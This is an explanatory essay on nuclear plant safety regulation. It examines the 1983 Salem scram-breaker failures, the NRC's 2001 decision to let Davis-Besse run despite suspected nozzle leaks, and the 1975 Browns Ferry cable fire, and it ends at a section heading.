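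The fullest timeline is in the answers that Denton's office at the NRC prepared in June 1983 for Joseph Biden, then a senator for neighbouring Delaware. At 9:55 p.m. on 22 February, Salem 1 was at 20% power and the crew was switching equipment from one electrical supply to another. Part of the supply failed, and the crew lost a reactor coolant pump, the controls and indicators for the main feedwater pump, and the normal lighting. A minute later, the water in one steam generator fell to the level at which the protection system signals a reactor trip. The supervisor ordered a manual trip at about the same time, and an operator tripped the reactor 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal.

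The staff assumed that the automatic signal had shut the reactor down, and told the NRC so. A computer had printed the time of each event, but the reviewers checked only the order, which looked right because the automatic signal came before the breakers opened. The delay between the two should have stood out, since a trip breaker normally opens in a fraction of a second. No procedure explicitly required anyone to examine the timing, and the reviewers were busy with the electrical fault and the feedwater pump. The assistant general manager approved the restart on the afternoon of 23 February.

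At 12:21 a.m. on 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in one steam generator again fell too low. This time there was no electrical failure to distract the operators, but they were unsure at first whether the trip signal was genuine, and the reactor kept running for about 25 seconds until they tripped it by hand. That figure comes from the plant's own report, the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983); the NRC's bulletin on the event gave about 30 seconds. Within about two hours, technicians had traced the failure to the undervoltage attachments. On 26 February, after questions from the NRC, plant staff rechecked the earlier printout and saw that the breakers had opened only on the manual signal.

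The Salem entry in the NRC's current list of significant precursors is dated 25 February. It describes a trip after 3 seconds at 25% power, followed three days later by one at 12%. The 1983 documents show that the entry has the trips in the right order, but gives the date of the later one and the wrong power level for the earlier one.

Neither event seriously threatened the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. Denton's staff also worked out what would happen if a typical Westinghouse reactor of this size lost all its main feedwater at full power. A manual trip within 30 seconds would prevent any appreciable heating. After about 90 seconds, the pressure would pass 3,200 pounds per square inch (22 megapascals). Pressure above that level might deform valves needed for emergency cooling. Without any trip, the pressure would peak at about 3,650 pounds per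 square inch.

Stopping the turbine after 30 seconds would lower that peak to about 2,700 even if the rods never went in, because the turbine would no longer draw steam and the steam generators would keep more of their water. But the stuck breakers at Salem also prevented the automatic turbine trip.

### Why both breakers stuck

Westinghouse had known for years that these breakers could stick. One malfunctioned at the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 1973. Early the next year, Westinghouse issued a bulletin and a letter recommending regular maintenance and a dry, or nearly dry, molybdenum disulphide lubricant. Salem's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, said it had been unaware of this advice. But it had Westinghouse's manuals for the breakers, which also recommended regular maintenance, and it did no maintenance on them between installing them in 1976 and January 1983. Denton's staff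 doubted that the plant would have followed the bulletin even if it had received it.

There had also been two warnings at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2. On 20 August 1982 one breaker failed to open during a test. The company blamed a failed coil and replaced it. On 6 January 1983 low water in a steam generator triggered a scram, and only one of the two breakers opened. The other opened 25 minutes later. This time the company blamed dirt and corrosion.

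The company reported both failures to the NRC, so the reporting system worked. Other plants had reported similar failures of one breaker in a pair, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. No one recognised that the breakers were identical and neglected in the same way, so whatever stopped one could stop both. The January event was easy to dismiss because the other breaker had worked as intended.

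The company then serviced all of Unit 1's trip breakers under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative. He had not heard of the 1974 advice either, so the crew did not follow its instructions on lubrication. Somebody had classified the work as unrelated to safety without consulting the engineering department, although the plant's instructions required it. The NRC's restart report found that the work therefore got no quality assurance review. All the breakers passed their tests afterwards, but two of them failed together the next month. The NRC blamed excessive wear from improper maintenance (NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant*).

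The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* describes as the largest until then. The NRC allowed the plant to restart after a staff evaluation dated 28 April. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky did not share his colleagues' confidence that the company had fixed the underlying causes. He objected that the documents behind the restart decision left out some of the most important evidence of bad management, which the NRC included only later, when it took enforcement action.

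### Ten years of argument

The Salem failure was an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), a kind of event that the NRC and the industry had been arguing about for a decade. The question arose in the late 1960s, and in September 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff published safety objectives for such events, with guidelines for analysing them. The reactor manufacturers replied that complying would cost too much for something so improbable, and they and the industry's research institute supplied further studies. The NRC's staff answered with a four-volume report, beginning with *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), which suggested that severe cases might be unacceptably frequent. The NRC's *Item A-9 ATWS* records that the agency listed the problem as an unresolved safety issue in January 1979.

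On 28 June 1980 operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama tried to scram the reactor from about 36% power for a planned shutdown, and 76 of its 185 control rods did not go all the way in. In a boiling-water reactor, each rod has its own drive, which uses water pressure to push it up from below, and the water this displaces has to drain into a shared set of pipes. A blocked drain had left these pipes nearly full on one side of the reactor, so the rods there had nowhere to push their water. The level instruments gave no warning because they measured a separate tank that had drained normally. The operators needed about a quarter of an hour and several attempts to get all the rods in.

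That September the NRC's staff proposed a rule requiring each plant to be evaluated individually. A group of 20 utilities, later 22, responded by petitioning for a fixed list of equipment for each type of reactor. Salem's owner belonged to the group. Joseph Hendrie, one of the commissioners, suggested a third version based on programmes to keep the scram system reliable. The NRC invited comments on all three. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) reports that 31 of the 39 replies came from utilities and that the most common comment was that no rule was needed. The staff's latest draft was about 95% complete when the breakers stuck in February 1983.

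### How little a clean record can prove

The industry could point to many years of successful scrams, but a record like that says very little about very small probabilities. If a scram fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect record is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 70 reactors each scrammed ten times a year for ten years without a failure, those 7,000 scrams would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,300. At that rate, these reactors would have a failed scram about every three years. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million scrams without a failure, or about 3,000 years of operation by 100 reactors.

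The usual way around this is to estimate how often one breaker fails, which takes only a few thousand tests, and then multiply. The precursor analysis of Salem assumed 1.5 failures in 1,000 demands, so two independent breakers would fail together about twice in a million. But the same analysis assumed that once one breaker has failed, the other fails with probability 0.19, which gives

0.0015 × 0.19 ≈ 0.0003

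or about 1 in 3,500. The tests of single breakers are the same in both calculations. The difference of more than a hundredfold comes from the assumption about common-cause failure, which is much harder to measure.

Biden asked how something so improbable could happen twice in three days. The two failures were linked because nobody had repaired the breakers after the failure on 22 February, so another was likely the next time the reactor needed an automatic scram. The Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a failed scram at 3.6 in 100,000 per demand, so two failures in two demands would have been about a one-in-a-billion coincidence if they had been independent.

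Denton's staff said that the Salem events would roughly double their estimate of 3 in 100,000. They also acknowledged that the true figure probably varied widely between plants, partly because of maintenance. Salem's managers could not have learned much from an industry-wide average about two breakers that had gone unserviced for years. The record could also be wrong, as the failure of 22 February counted as a successful automatic scram until 26 February.

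### The rule and its cost

The NRC issued the ATWS rule, section 50.62 of its regulations, in June 1984. The rule largely followed the utilities' approach of prescribing equipment by reactor type.

| Reactor type | Equipment required |
|---|---|
| All pressurised-water reactors | A system separate from the scram system, and of a different design, that automatically starts auxiliary feedwater and trips the turbine |
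| Pressurised-water reactors by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering | Also a second scram system of a different design, from the sensor output to the point where it cuts power to the rods |
| All boiling-water reactors | A second system for triggering rod insertion; high-capacity injection of boron, which absorbs neutrons; automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps |

Stopping the recirculation pumps lets more steam collect in the core of a boiling-water reactor, reducing its power. Injecting boron would also have worked at Browns Ferry 3, but a second trigger would not have emptied the full pipes. The text reproduced by CustomsMobile requires boron injection to start automatically only at plants that received construction permits after 26 July 1984 or already had this feature.

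The case against any rule, as Minogue summarised it, was that existing scram systems met approved standards and had redundancy and some diversity, and that the NRC could deal individually with any plant that had a problem, such as Salem. He put the cost of the proposed changes at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million in all. He replied that protection against random failures does not protect against failures with a shared cause, that reactors need their scram systems about ten times a year, and that the staff's analysis found the changes worth the money. Dealing with plants individually would also require the NRC to know which ones had a problem, and it learned of Salem's only after both breakers had failed twice.

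The final rule did not require Westinghouse reactors such as Salem to install a second scram system, although Minogue's staff had proposed one for them because of Salem. William Kerr, of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had asked how new equipment would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and poor management. His question was fair, since a company that neglects one system may also neglect a second. Still, a second system with different parts would be less likely to fail at the same time for the same reason. The consequences of a failed scram were also milder in Westinghouse reactors. For Salem, Westinghouse calculated a peak pressure of about 3,240 pounds per square inch after a total loss of main feedwater, even if the operators waited five minutes to trip the reactor.

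Engineers made a simpler repair at Salem, wiring the automatic signal to the shunt trips as well as the undervoltage attachments. This would have prevented both failures, though a jam in a breaker's main mechanism could still defeat both devices.

### Generic Letter 83-28

The NRC spread the news quickly this time. It issued its bulletin on 25 February, the day of the second failure. The bulletin told plants with the same type of breaker to test those breakers promptly. A month later, Eisenhut (1983), in *Transmittal of NUREG-0977 Relative to the ATWS Events at Salem Generating Station*, told every licensee with a water-cooled reactor to review the findings and use them in staff training.

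Generic Letter 83-28, issued in July 1983, dealt with the management failures that the equipment rule could not fix. After an unplanned trip, plants had to carry out a systematic review before restarting, using qualified reviewers, criteria for deciding whether a restart was safe, and records detailed enough to establish the timing of events. They also had to classify the parts of the scram system as safety-related, test equipment after maintenance, and keep manufacturers' technical information complete and up to date. The industry's Nuclear Utility Task Action Committee designed a shared programme for handling that information.

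The NRC estimated that the paperwork would take licensees 50,233 hours a year, or about 25 full-time jobs across the industry. The review after a trip probably gave the most benefit for the effort, because someone could have found the 3.6-second delay at Salem just by subtracting one time from another in the computer's existing record.

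## Deciding whether a plant may keep running: Davis-Besse in 2001 and 2002

Salem's managers restarted their reactor because they did not know anything was wrong. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC faced a harder decision about Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. NRC staff thought reactor water was probably leaking through cracked metal at the top of the reactor. The plant's licence did not allow such a leak, but nobody could check for one without shutting the plant down. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the next refuelling. The NRC let the plant run seven weeks past the original deadline for the inspection, and workers then found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) ranks this among the most serious nuclear safety events in American history.

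### How acid ate through the steel

The lid, or head, was 6.63 inches (17 centimetres) of carbon steel, lined with about 5 millimetres of stainless steel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through it to carry the control rods and their drives. A weld near the inner surface sealed each nozzle to the head.

The nozzles were made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack slowly under stress in hot water. A crack through a nozzle or its weld lets reactor water into the narrow gap between the nozzle and the head. The water contains boric acid, because boron helps control the nuclear reaction. Escaping water usually flashes to steam and leaves dry white crystals that do little harm. But if the steel stays wet, the water evaporates gradually and the remaining acid becomes more concentrated. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation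 Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, tests had shown that acid from a leaking nozzle could eat away about 4 inches (10 centimetres) of carbon steel a year. At that rate, the acid would get through the head in about 20 months.

Engineers worried most about circumferential cracks, which run around a nozzle and can sever it. Pressure would then eject the nozzle, and coolant would escape through the hole. The industry and the NRC considered axial cracks, which run along the nozzle, a minor problem because they are much less likely to sever it. But the damage at Davis-Besse came mainly from a long axial crack in nozzle 3.

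Workers found the damage by chance on 5 March 2002, or on 7 March according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). They had been repairing nozzle 3, and it tipped sideways as they withdrew the repair machine. Six and a half inches of steel should have held the nozzle in place. Beside it they found a pineapple-sized cavity, with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches (130 to 190 square centimetres), that went all the way through the carbon steel. Only the lining, which was not designed for this purpose, had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (15 megapascals). The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

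In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months after the shutdown on 16 February 2002. FirstEnergy had originally wanted to run until 31 March, which was only about two weeks before the head would have failed on the shortest estimate. The NRC warned that it knew little about how fast the cracking and corrosion had progressed, so even the shortest estimate was uncertain.

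### The signs and their innocent explanations

The acid had been causing corrosion for at least four years. Most of the signs below come from GAO's review, and the people who saw them usually had an explanation.

| Date | Sign | How people explained or handled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s onwards | Staff could inspect and clean the head only through 18 openings, each 5 by 7 inches | FirstEnergy postponed a modification that would have improved access, mainly because of its cost |
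| 1996 onwards | Boric acid built up on the head, especially around nozzle 3 | It came from leaking flanges above the head, and dry crystals were harmless |
| Mid-1998 | Unidentified coolant leakage rose from about 0.06 to as much as 0.8 gallons a minute | Most of it came from a relief valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999 |
| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid fouled the containment air coolers, and staff had to clean them 28 times | Cleaning became routine maintenance |
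| 1998 to 2002 | Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust turned up in their filters | NRC inspectors called this a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| After the 1999 repair | Unidentified leakage stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute | It was below the limit of 1 gallon, and the NRC considered the repair effective |
| April 2000 | Photographs showed rust-coloured acid on the head | NRC inspectors assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting |

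The relief valve really was leaking, and it caused so much of the water loss that it hid the leak in the head. FirstEnergy later estimated that nozzle 3 had leaked only 0.025 gallons (about a tenth of a litre) a minute, a fortieth of the limit. The NRC had set that limit in 1973 based on what instruments could measure, but much smaller leaks can ruin steel.

The rust should have been harder to dismiss, because it meant that something was corroding carbon steel, whereas the white crystals could have come from almost any leak of reactor water. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of the NRC's two resident inspectors. The inspector did not remember them and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant anyway. The company's work orders recorded that staff had cleaned the head, but the staff had left some of the boric acid on it because the restart schedule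 limited how much work they could do.

The NRC's regional office was concentrating on plants with worse reputations, and twice left the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse vacant for most of a year. In 2000 the NRC also began limiting its inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so they no longer covered leakage below the limit. Davis-Besse received only Green ratings. The NRC had dissolved its operating-experience office in 1999, but that office had not flagged boric acid corrosion as a pressing problem either.

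Two American plants had found significant corrosion on their reactor heads in 1987, and a French reactor, Bugey 3, had a cracked nozzle in 1991. France then required thorough inspections at every refuelling, while Japan replaced the heads it considered most vulnerable before finding any cracks. American owners' groups argued in 1993 that routine inspections for boric acid would reveal a leak long before it weakened the head, and the NRC agreed. The NRC's task force found that the agency had not independently checked how well plants carried out these inspections. At Davis-Besse, acid from the flanges covered the surface that inspectors needed to see.

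### Bulletin 2001-01 and the draft order

In the spring of 2001, large circumferential cracks were found in several nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. The industry had considered such cracks highly improbable. The NRC and the industry ranked the country's 69 pressurised-water reactors by how long they had run and at what temperature, since both seemed to promote cracking. Five reactors were already known to have cracks, and another seven, including Davis-Besse, were similar enough to Oconee to count as highly susceptible.

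In August, the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which gave the owners of these reactors 30 days to provide plans for inspecting their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Among the highly susceptible reactors, only Davis-Besse and D.C. Cook Unit 2, in Michigan, were not scheduled for inspection by that date. FirstEnergy proposed inspecting Davis-Besse in April 2002, after shutting it down to refuel on 31 March.

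NRC staff and FirstEnergy argued about the risk throughout the autumn, and the staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the deadline. Meanwhile the evidence got stronger. By the end of November, all six other reactors of the same make had found cracked nozzles. GAO counted circumferential cracks at three of them, while the NRC's task force counted all but one. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had cracks and leaks too. Six out of six is a small sample, but a standard rule for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, still puts the chance that the seventh reactor had them at

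(6 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.875

or seven in eight.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to:

- lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F (318°C to 314°C), to slow the cracking;
- assign a specific operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed;
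- shut down by 16 February instead of 31 March.

NRC managers asked the staff whether they had concerns about the plant running until February. Some did, but none told the managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough for a nozzle to come out. The NRC accepted the offer within days and dropped the order. The burden of proof had in effect shifted from FirstEnergy, which the bulletin had asked to justify running past December, to the staff, who would have had to show that a nozzle was likely to fail.

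The earlier shutdown was the only concession that clearly reduced the risk. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", since such a small drop in temperature would barely slow the cracks over seven weeks. But the staff gave weight to having an operator whose only job was to start emergency cooling. After approving the delay, they learned that this operator would have other duties.

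### The risk estimate

The NRC's estimate multiplied two numbers. The staff put the chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious leak at 0.02 a year. They took the chance that such a leak would lead to core damage, 0.0027, from FirstEnergy. The added risk was therefore

0.02 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.000054 a year

or about 1 in 18,500. For the 47 days from 31 December to 16 February, this comes to

0.000054 × 47/365 ≈ 0.000007

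The NRC recorded a slightly lower figure, 5 in a million.

FirstEnergy had its own estimate of how often a nozzle would fail, about an eighth of the NRC's. It started from 16 leaking nozzles at five similar plants and assumed that all the leaks had appeared within the last two fuel cycles of 18 months each:

16 / (5 × 2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.1 leaks per reactor-year

The company based its argument that the plant was safe on a calculation that implied about one leaking nozzle a year, although the plant's technical specifications allowed no such leaks. The calculation also left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head, which a contractor had judged not to be susceptible to circumferential cracks. Three of those four, including nozzle 3, turned out to have cracks right through their walls.

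GAO hired three engineering professors, John Lee, Thomas Pigford and Gary Was, to examine the NRC's figures. Their strongest objection was that the NRC had considered only circumferential cracks and ignored corrosion of the head. The NRC replied that all six similar plants had found only dry crystals and no corrosion, and that it had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head. That was a reasonable defence of the staff in Washington, but photographs held at the plant showed otherwise.

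The second number was probably too low as well. Nearly all of the 0.0027 came from possible failures of the pumps that recirculate spilled coolant from the containment sump back into the reactor. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, reported that debris at Davis-Besse could have plugged this sump and that the high-pressure injection pumps had a design fault. The plant would have depended on this equipment if a hole had opened in the head. These faults partly explain the event's high score in the precursor programme.

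GAO and the NRC also disagreed about whether the estimated risk was acceptable. Under the NRC's guidance, the staff would not normally approve a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk of core damage. GAO compared this limit with the yearly figure, which was five times higher. The NRC replied that the plant would run for only seven weeks, so the increase averaged over the year was about 5 in a million, which the guidance allowed with further analysis.

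The NRC was right that seven weeks carry less risk than a year, but a regulator that averages a short risk over a whole year can justify almost anything brief enough. A plant could run for one week at 52 times the yearly limit and still pass. GAO pointed to another NRC limit, 5 in 10 million, for temporarily relaxing technical specifications. The estimate was ten times that limit. The NRC answered that the limit covered only equipment that was out of service, which meant the agency had no limit designed for the decision it was making.

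It's also unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. Some officials told GAO that they had relied on it, and one said he had ignored it. Another thought the data were too poor for a good estimate and favoured the shutdown order.

### The five principles applied to Davis-Besse

The NRC staff had no guidance on when to shut a plant, so they used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC had written for requests to change a licence. The guide lists five principles but does not rank them, and it has no instructions for what to do if a plant fails some of them. The staff applied the principles in mid-September 2001, and the NRC applied them again in a written evaluation in December 2002, a year after its decision.

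| Principle | Staff, September 2001 | NRC, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| The plant complies with the rules | Met | Met, because the inspections followed the industry code |
| It keeps enough defence in depth | Not met | Met, because all three barriers to radiation were intact |
| It keeps enough safety margin | Not met | Met, because even the largest known cracks left nozzles far from breaking |
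| Any added risk is small | Not met | Met, on the estimate of 5 in a million |
| Someone monitors the result | Not met | Not relevant to such a short period |

The staff's September answers fit the evidence available in November 2001 better than the later ones, except perhaps on the first principle. The industry code let inspectors leave the insulation on the head, so a plant could comply without anybody seeing all the nozzles. The technical specifications prohibited any leak there, and a leak was likely. GAO reported that the staff had later decided the plant was probably not complying, but the NRC denied this.

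One of the three barriers in defence in depth was the reactor coolant system, which includes the nozzles. The NRC thought the nozzles were probably cracked, so it could not know that this barrier was intact.

The NRC's best argument was that the nozzles had enough safety margin. Cracked nozzles found elsewhere had kept considerable strength, and cracks would not grow much in seven weeks. When workers inspected Davis-Besse, the number and extent of the cracks matched what the NRC staff had expected. But this argument covered only the nozzles and not the steel around them.

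The monitoring principle was not met because the plant could not reliably detect such a small leak while running. Keeping the delay short limited the risk but would not have revealed whether the assumptions were wrong. At least three principles were in doubt and the fourth rested on a weak estimate, so the guidance gave little support for the delay, even without knowledge of the cavity.

GAO was more cautious. It severely criticised the process but did not "necessarily question" the decision itself, given what the NRC knew and the fact that no accident followed. The second reason is weak, because a poor decision can still turn out well. The three professors thought a proper analysis would have clearly favoured a prompt shutdown, but their own analysis took account of a cavity that nobody had found when the decision was made.

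### The inquiries and the NRC's replies

The NRC's task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It found that the NRC, the plant and the industry had not followed up on earlier cracking and corrosion, that FirstEnergy had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had never combined what its own staff knew. Paperiello (2002), in *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*, recorded that senior managers generally agreed with the task force's recommendations but rejected two because they thought existing procedures already covered them.

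The task force did not examine the shutdown decision in detail, because the NRC's Inspector General was already investigating it. In December 2002 the Inspector General concluded that the NRC had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the Inspector General's conclusion, because the NRC had not documented the key meetings, including the one at which it decided to let the plant run. The NRC's own guidance required such records. Without them, it could not prove that it had put safety first, or reconstruct its reasoning for use in future decisions.

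The Inspector General's second report, in 2003, blamed poor communication. It concluded that inspectors would have recognised what the 2000 photographs meant if they had known about the NRC's wider work on boric acid. The NRC replied that the real cause was a lack of knowledge, since inspectors had told the region about the clogged filters and fouled coolers but hardly anybody expected acid deposits to be wet and corrosive. Both accounts are plausible, because some people in the agency knew about the corrosion tests and the inspectors did not.

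GAO also accused the NRC of demanding an impossible standard of proof, because the agency believed it needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown but could get that evidence only by shutting the plant. The NRC answered that its lawyers had not objected to the draft order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of a legal basis. If so, the agency could have ordered the shutdown on the evidence it had, but chose not to. By 2004 it had ordered only one operating power plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in 1987.

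The NRC rejected two of GAO's five recommendations outright, including one to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions. It said its rules already covered the vast majority of cases, and that senior managers should decide the unusual ones after consulting experts. Unusual cases do require some judgement, but they are also the ones in which a company has the most to gain from negotiating. Guidance could at least have settled in advance who had to prove what.

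The other was to assess each plant's safety culture, meaning whether its managers and staff put safety first. The NRC thought such assessments were subjective and would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to watch for warning signs, not to tell companies how to organise themselves, and that Canada, Finland and several other countries already made such assessments. The NRC had examined safety culture at Davis-Besse before allowing it to restart. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems.

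The NRC argued in its defence that it must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. It also pointed out, correctly, that a shutdown on 31 December would have found the same corrosion. This limits the blame for the final decision. The extra seven weeks of operation added to the danger, but most of the damage had already happened during the years of missed signs.

### Penalties, costs and the lessons-learned programme

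In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million against FirstEnergy, the largest the agency had proposed until then. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in the autumn of 2001. It agreed to pay $28 million, and the government deferred prosecution. A grand jury also indicted two former employees and a contractor. Juries convicted both former employees, an engineering manager in 2007 and a systems engineer in 2008, and acquitted the contractor.

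The plant stayed shut for just over two years. FirstEnergy installed a new head, replaced the plant's management and spent about $640 million on the shutdown and preparations for restart. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004. The fine and settlement together came to about a twentieth of the $640 million. FirstEnergy would have had a strong financial reason to open up and clean the head in the 1990s if its managers had believed that the acid could cause this much damage.

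The NRC required thorough head inspections and trained its inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion. GAO thought this made another case of severe head corrosion unlikely, but was less confident about the agency's broader practices. Earlier task forces on the Indian Point, Millstone and South Texas plants had also found problems with inspector training and information sharing. Nobody had checked whether the remedies worked. In 2004 NRC officials agreed that they needed a system to check this, but they had no plans to create one.

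The NRC later set up a permanent Lessons-Learned Program, which it reviews every year. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2026 Commission Papers* (2026), the commissioners responded to the latest review on 31 July 2026. In March, they had responded to staff recommendations for revising the baseline inspections that every plant receives.

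## Turning an event into a rule: the Browns Ferry fire

The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama exposed a weakness in how the whole industry ran its electrical cables. Correcting it required a general rule, whereas the corrosion at Davis-Besse led to better inspections of one part of a reactor. The NRC took more than five years to write the rule, and some plants took decades to comply.

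### The fire of 22 March 1975

Browns Ferry belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Two of its boiling-water reactors were running at full power that Saturday, and a third was under construction. Cables ran from the control room down into a cable spreading room shared by both reactors, and then through the walls into the reactor buildings. Air pressure was slightly lower on the reactor side, so air flowed toward it through any gap. Workers had opened a seal in the wall to add cables and were plugging it again with polyurethane foam. They found leaks by holding a candle to the gap and watching the flame.

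Most of the times below come from Comey's *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1976), a campaigner's account that quotes the NRC and TVA investigations at length. At about 12:20 p.m. the draught pulled the candle flame into the gap, where it lit the foam. The workers hit the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole and emptied several extinguishers. The draught carried the fire through the wall, and according to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) the workers apparently did not realise it was spreading on the other side. The fire damaged only a few feet of cable in the spreading room, but beyond the wall it burned through an area of about 40 by 20 feet (12 by 6 metres) packed with cable trays.

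Raising the alarm took about 15 minutes, partly because the plant's instructions gave conflicting telephone numbers. At 12:40 the Unit 1 operator noticed that the emergency core cooling pumps had started by themselves. When he stopped equipment he did not need, it started again. He scrammed the reactor at 12:51, and Unit 2 was scrammed at 1:00. By then the insulation was burning off the cables, and bare wires were touching each other and the metal trays. From 12:55 Unit 1 lost its main feedwater, all its emergency core cooling and its steam-driven isolation cooling pump. Only a pump that served the control rod drives was still supplying water to the core.

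That pump could not keep up with the boiling, and by 1:30 the operator was worried about uncovering the core. The crew still controlled four relief valves and used them to lower the pressure from 1,020 to below 350 pounds per square inch (7 to 2.4 megapascals), so that a condensate booster pump, which was not part of the emergency equipment, could force water in. The water level fell from about 200 inches (5 metres) above the core to 48 inches (1.2 metres) before this worked. At about 6 p.m. the crew lost control of the relief valves too. The pressure rose, and the booster pump could not inject water again until they regained control at 9:50. Normal shutdown cooling began the next morning, at 4:00 in Comey's account and at 9:10 in the NRC's precursor report.

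Meanwhile, the fire chief from nearby Athens spent the afternoon recommending water. He argued that the hot wires would keep reigniting until something cooled them, which carbon dioxide and dry powder could not do. The plant superintendent consulted people by telephone and kept refusing. He gave in at about 6 p.m. according to the chief, or about 7 p.m. according to Nuclear Engineering International, and water put the fire out in about 20 minutes. The plant declared it out at 7:45 p.m., nearly seven and a half hours after it started. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* says the fire lasted almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

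The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) called the loss of redundant safety equipment the most significant damage, but maintained that adequate cooling "was always available". This is hard to reconcile with the operator's fears, or with the score of 0.4 that the precursor programme later gave the fire. Part of the difference may come from what the evaluation counted as "available". For example, Unit 2's control rod pump could have supplied Unit 1 through a series of valves, but the operators did not know that at the time. The fire was a common-cause failure because the cables for redundant equipment ran close together. "That sorta shoots your redundancy," an NRC official said on the evening of the fire, when TVA told him that the cables for both reactors came through one room.

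### What people knew beforehand

*Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025), the NRC's most recent history of fires at nuclear plants, describes a major fire at the San Onofre plant in California in 1968 and 39 more fire-related incidents at American plants between then and the Browns Ferry fire. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule that plants should use noncombustible and heat-resistant materials "wherever practical", but it did not specify how far apart cables for redundant equipment had to be.

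The commission had also published three notices about fires in polyurethane foam at other kinds of sites. The last, in 1974, described a fire that ran the whole length of a 131-metre tunnel under construction. Workers had put fire-retardant paint on only 46 metres of the foam lining. Browns Ferry had the same problem, because nobody had yet applied the fire-retardant layer that its design called for over the foam. Tests after the Browns Ferry fire found that this layer was extremely effective at keeping the foam from igniting. The 1974 notice also warned that common laboratory tests classed foams as slow-burning or self-extinguishing even though they burned fast in real fires. TVA had relied on such a test, and had not run it on the sheet foam that caught fire.

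Comey concludes that the electricians were the only group at the plant who knew both that the sealing material was flammable and that the seals were being tested with candles. One of them said, "I never did like it." In 1973 an engineer burned some of the material in the superintendent's office to show him that it was flammable. The superintendent later said he had known this but had never imagined that anyone was testing the seals with candles. Other managers knew about the candles but thought the foam would not burn.

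Two days before the big fire, the same work started a small one, which workers put out. Four shift supervisors discussed it and agreed that the use of candles should stop. Someone entered the fire in the plant log, managers discussed it briefly the next day, and the work continued as before. The NRC's investigators found that people had not always reported earlier foam fires to the right managers, and that nothing had changed when they did. The small fire was a very clear precursor, since it had the same cause as the big one and differed mainly in how soon somebody put it out.

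The regulator had its own warning about the cables a year and a day before the fire. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes a government memo from that day, which recorded a concern that the plant's cable installations fell short of both its safety analysis and good industry practice. The plant had been inspected 209 times by the time of the fire. When a senator asked why none of those inspections had led to a correction, the NRC replied that its inspectors looked at samples and relied largely on the companies to check themselves.

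The superintendent's resistance to water also had official backing. According to a history on the NRC's blog, by the late 1960s fire experts favoured water even around electrical equipment, because it cools a fire as well as smothering it. Insurers recommended it for nuclear plants, and the Atomic Energy Commission's own weapons plants had added it. But the commission's reactor regulators feared that water would short-circuit the backup safety systems, and encouraged carbon dioxide instead. The spreading room at Browns Ferry therefore had a carbon dioxide system but no fire hoses. Water can indeed cause short circuits, but the fire was left burning for seven hours and caused hundreds of them. Twelve days after the fire, the NRC told plants in a bulletin that an intense electrical fire might eventually need water.

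### From recommendations to Appendix R

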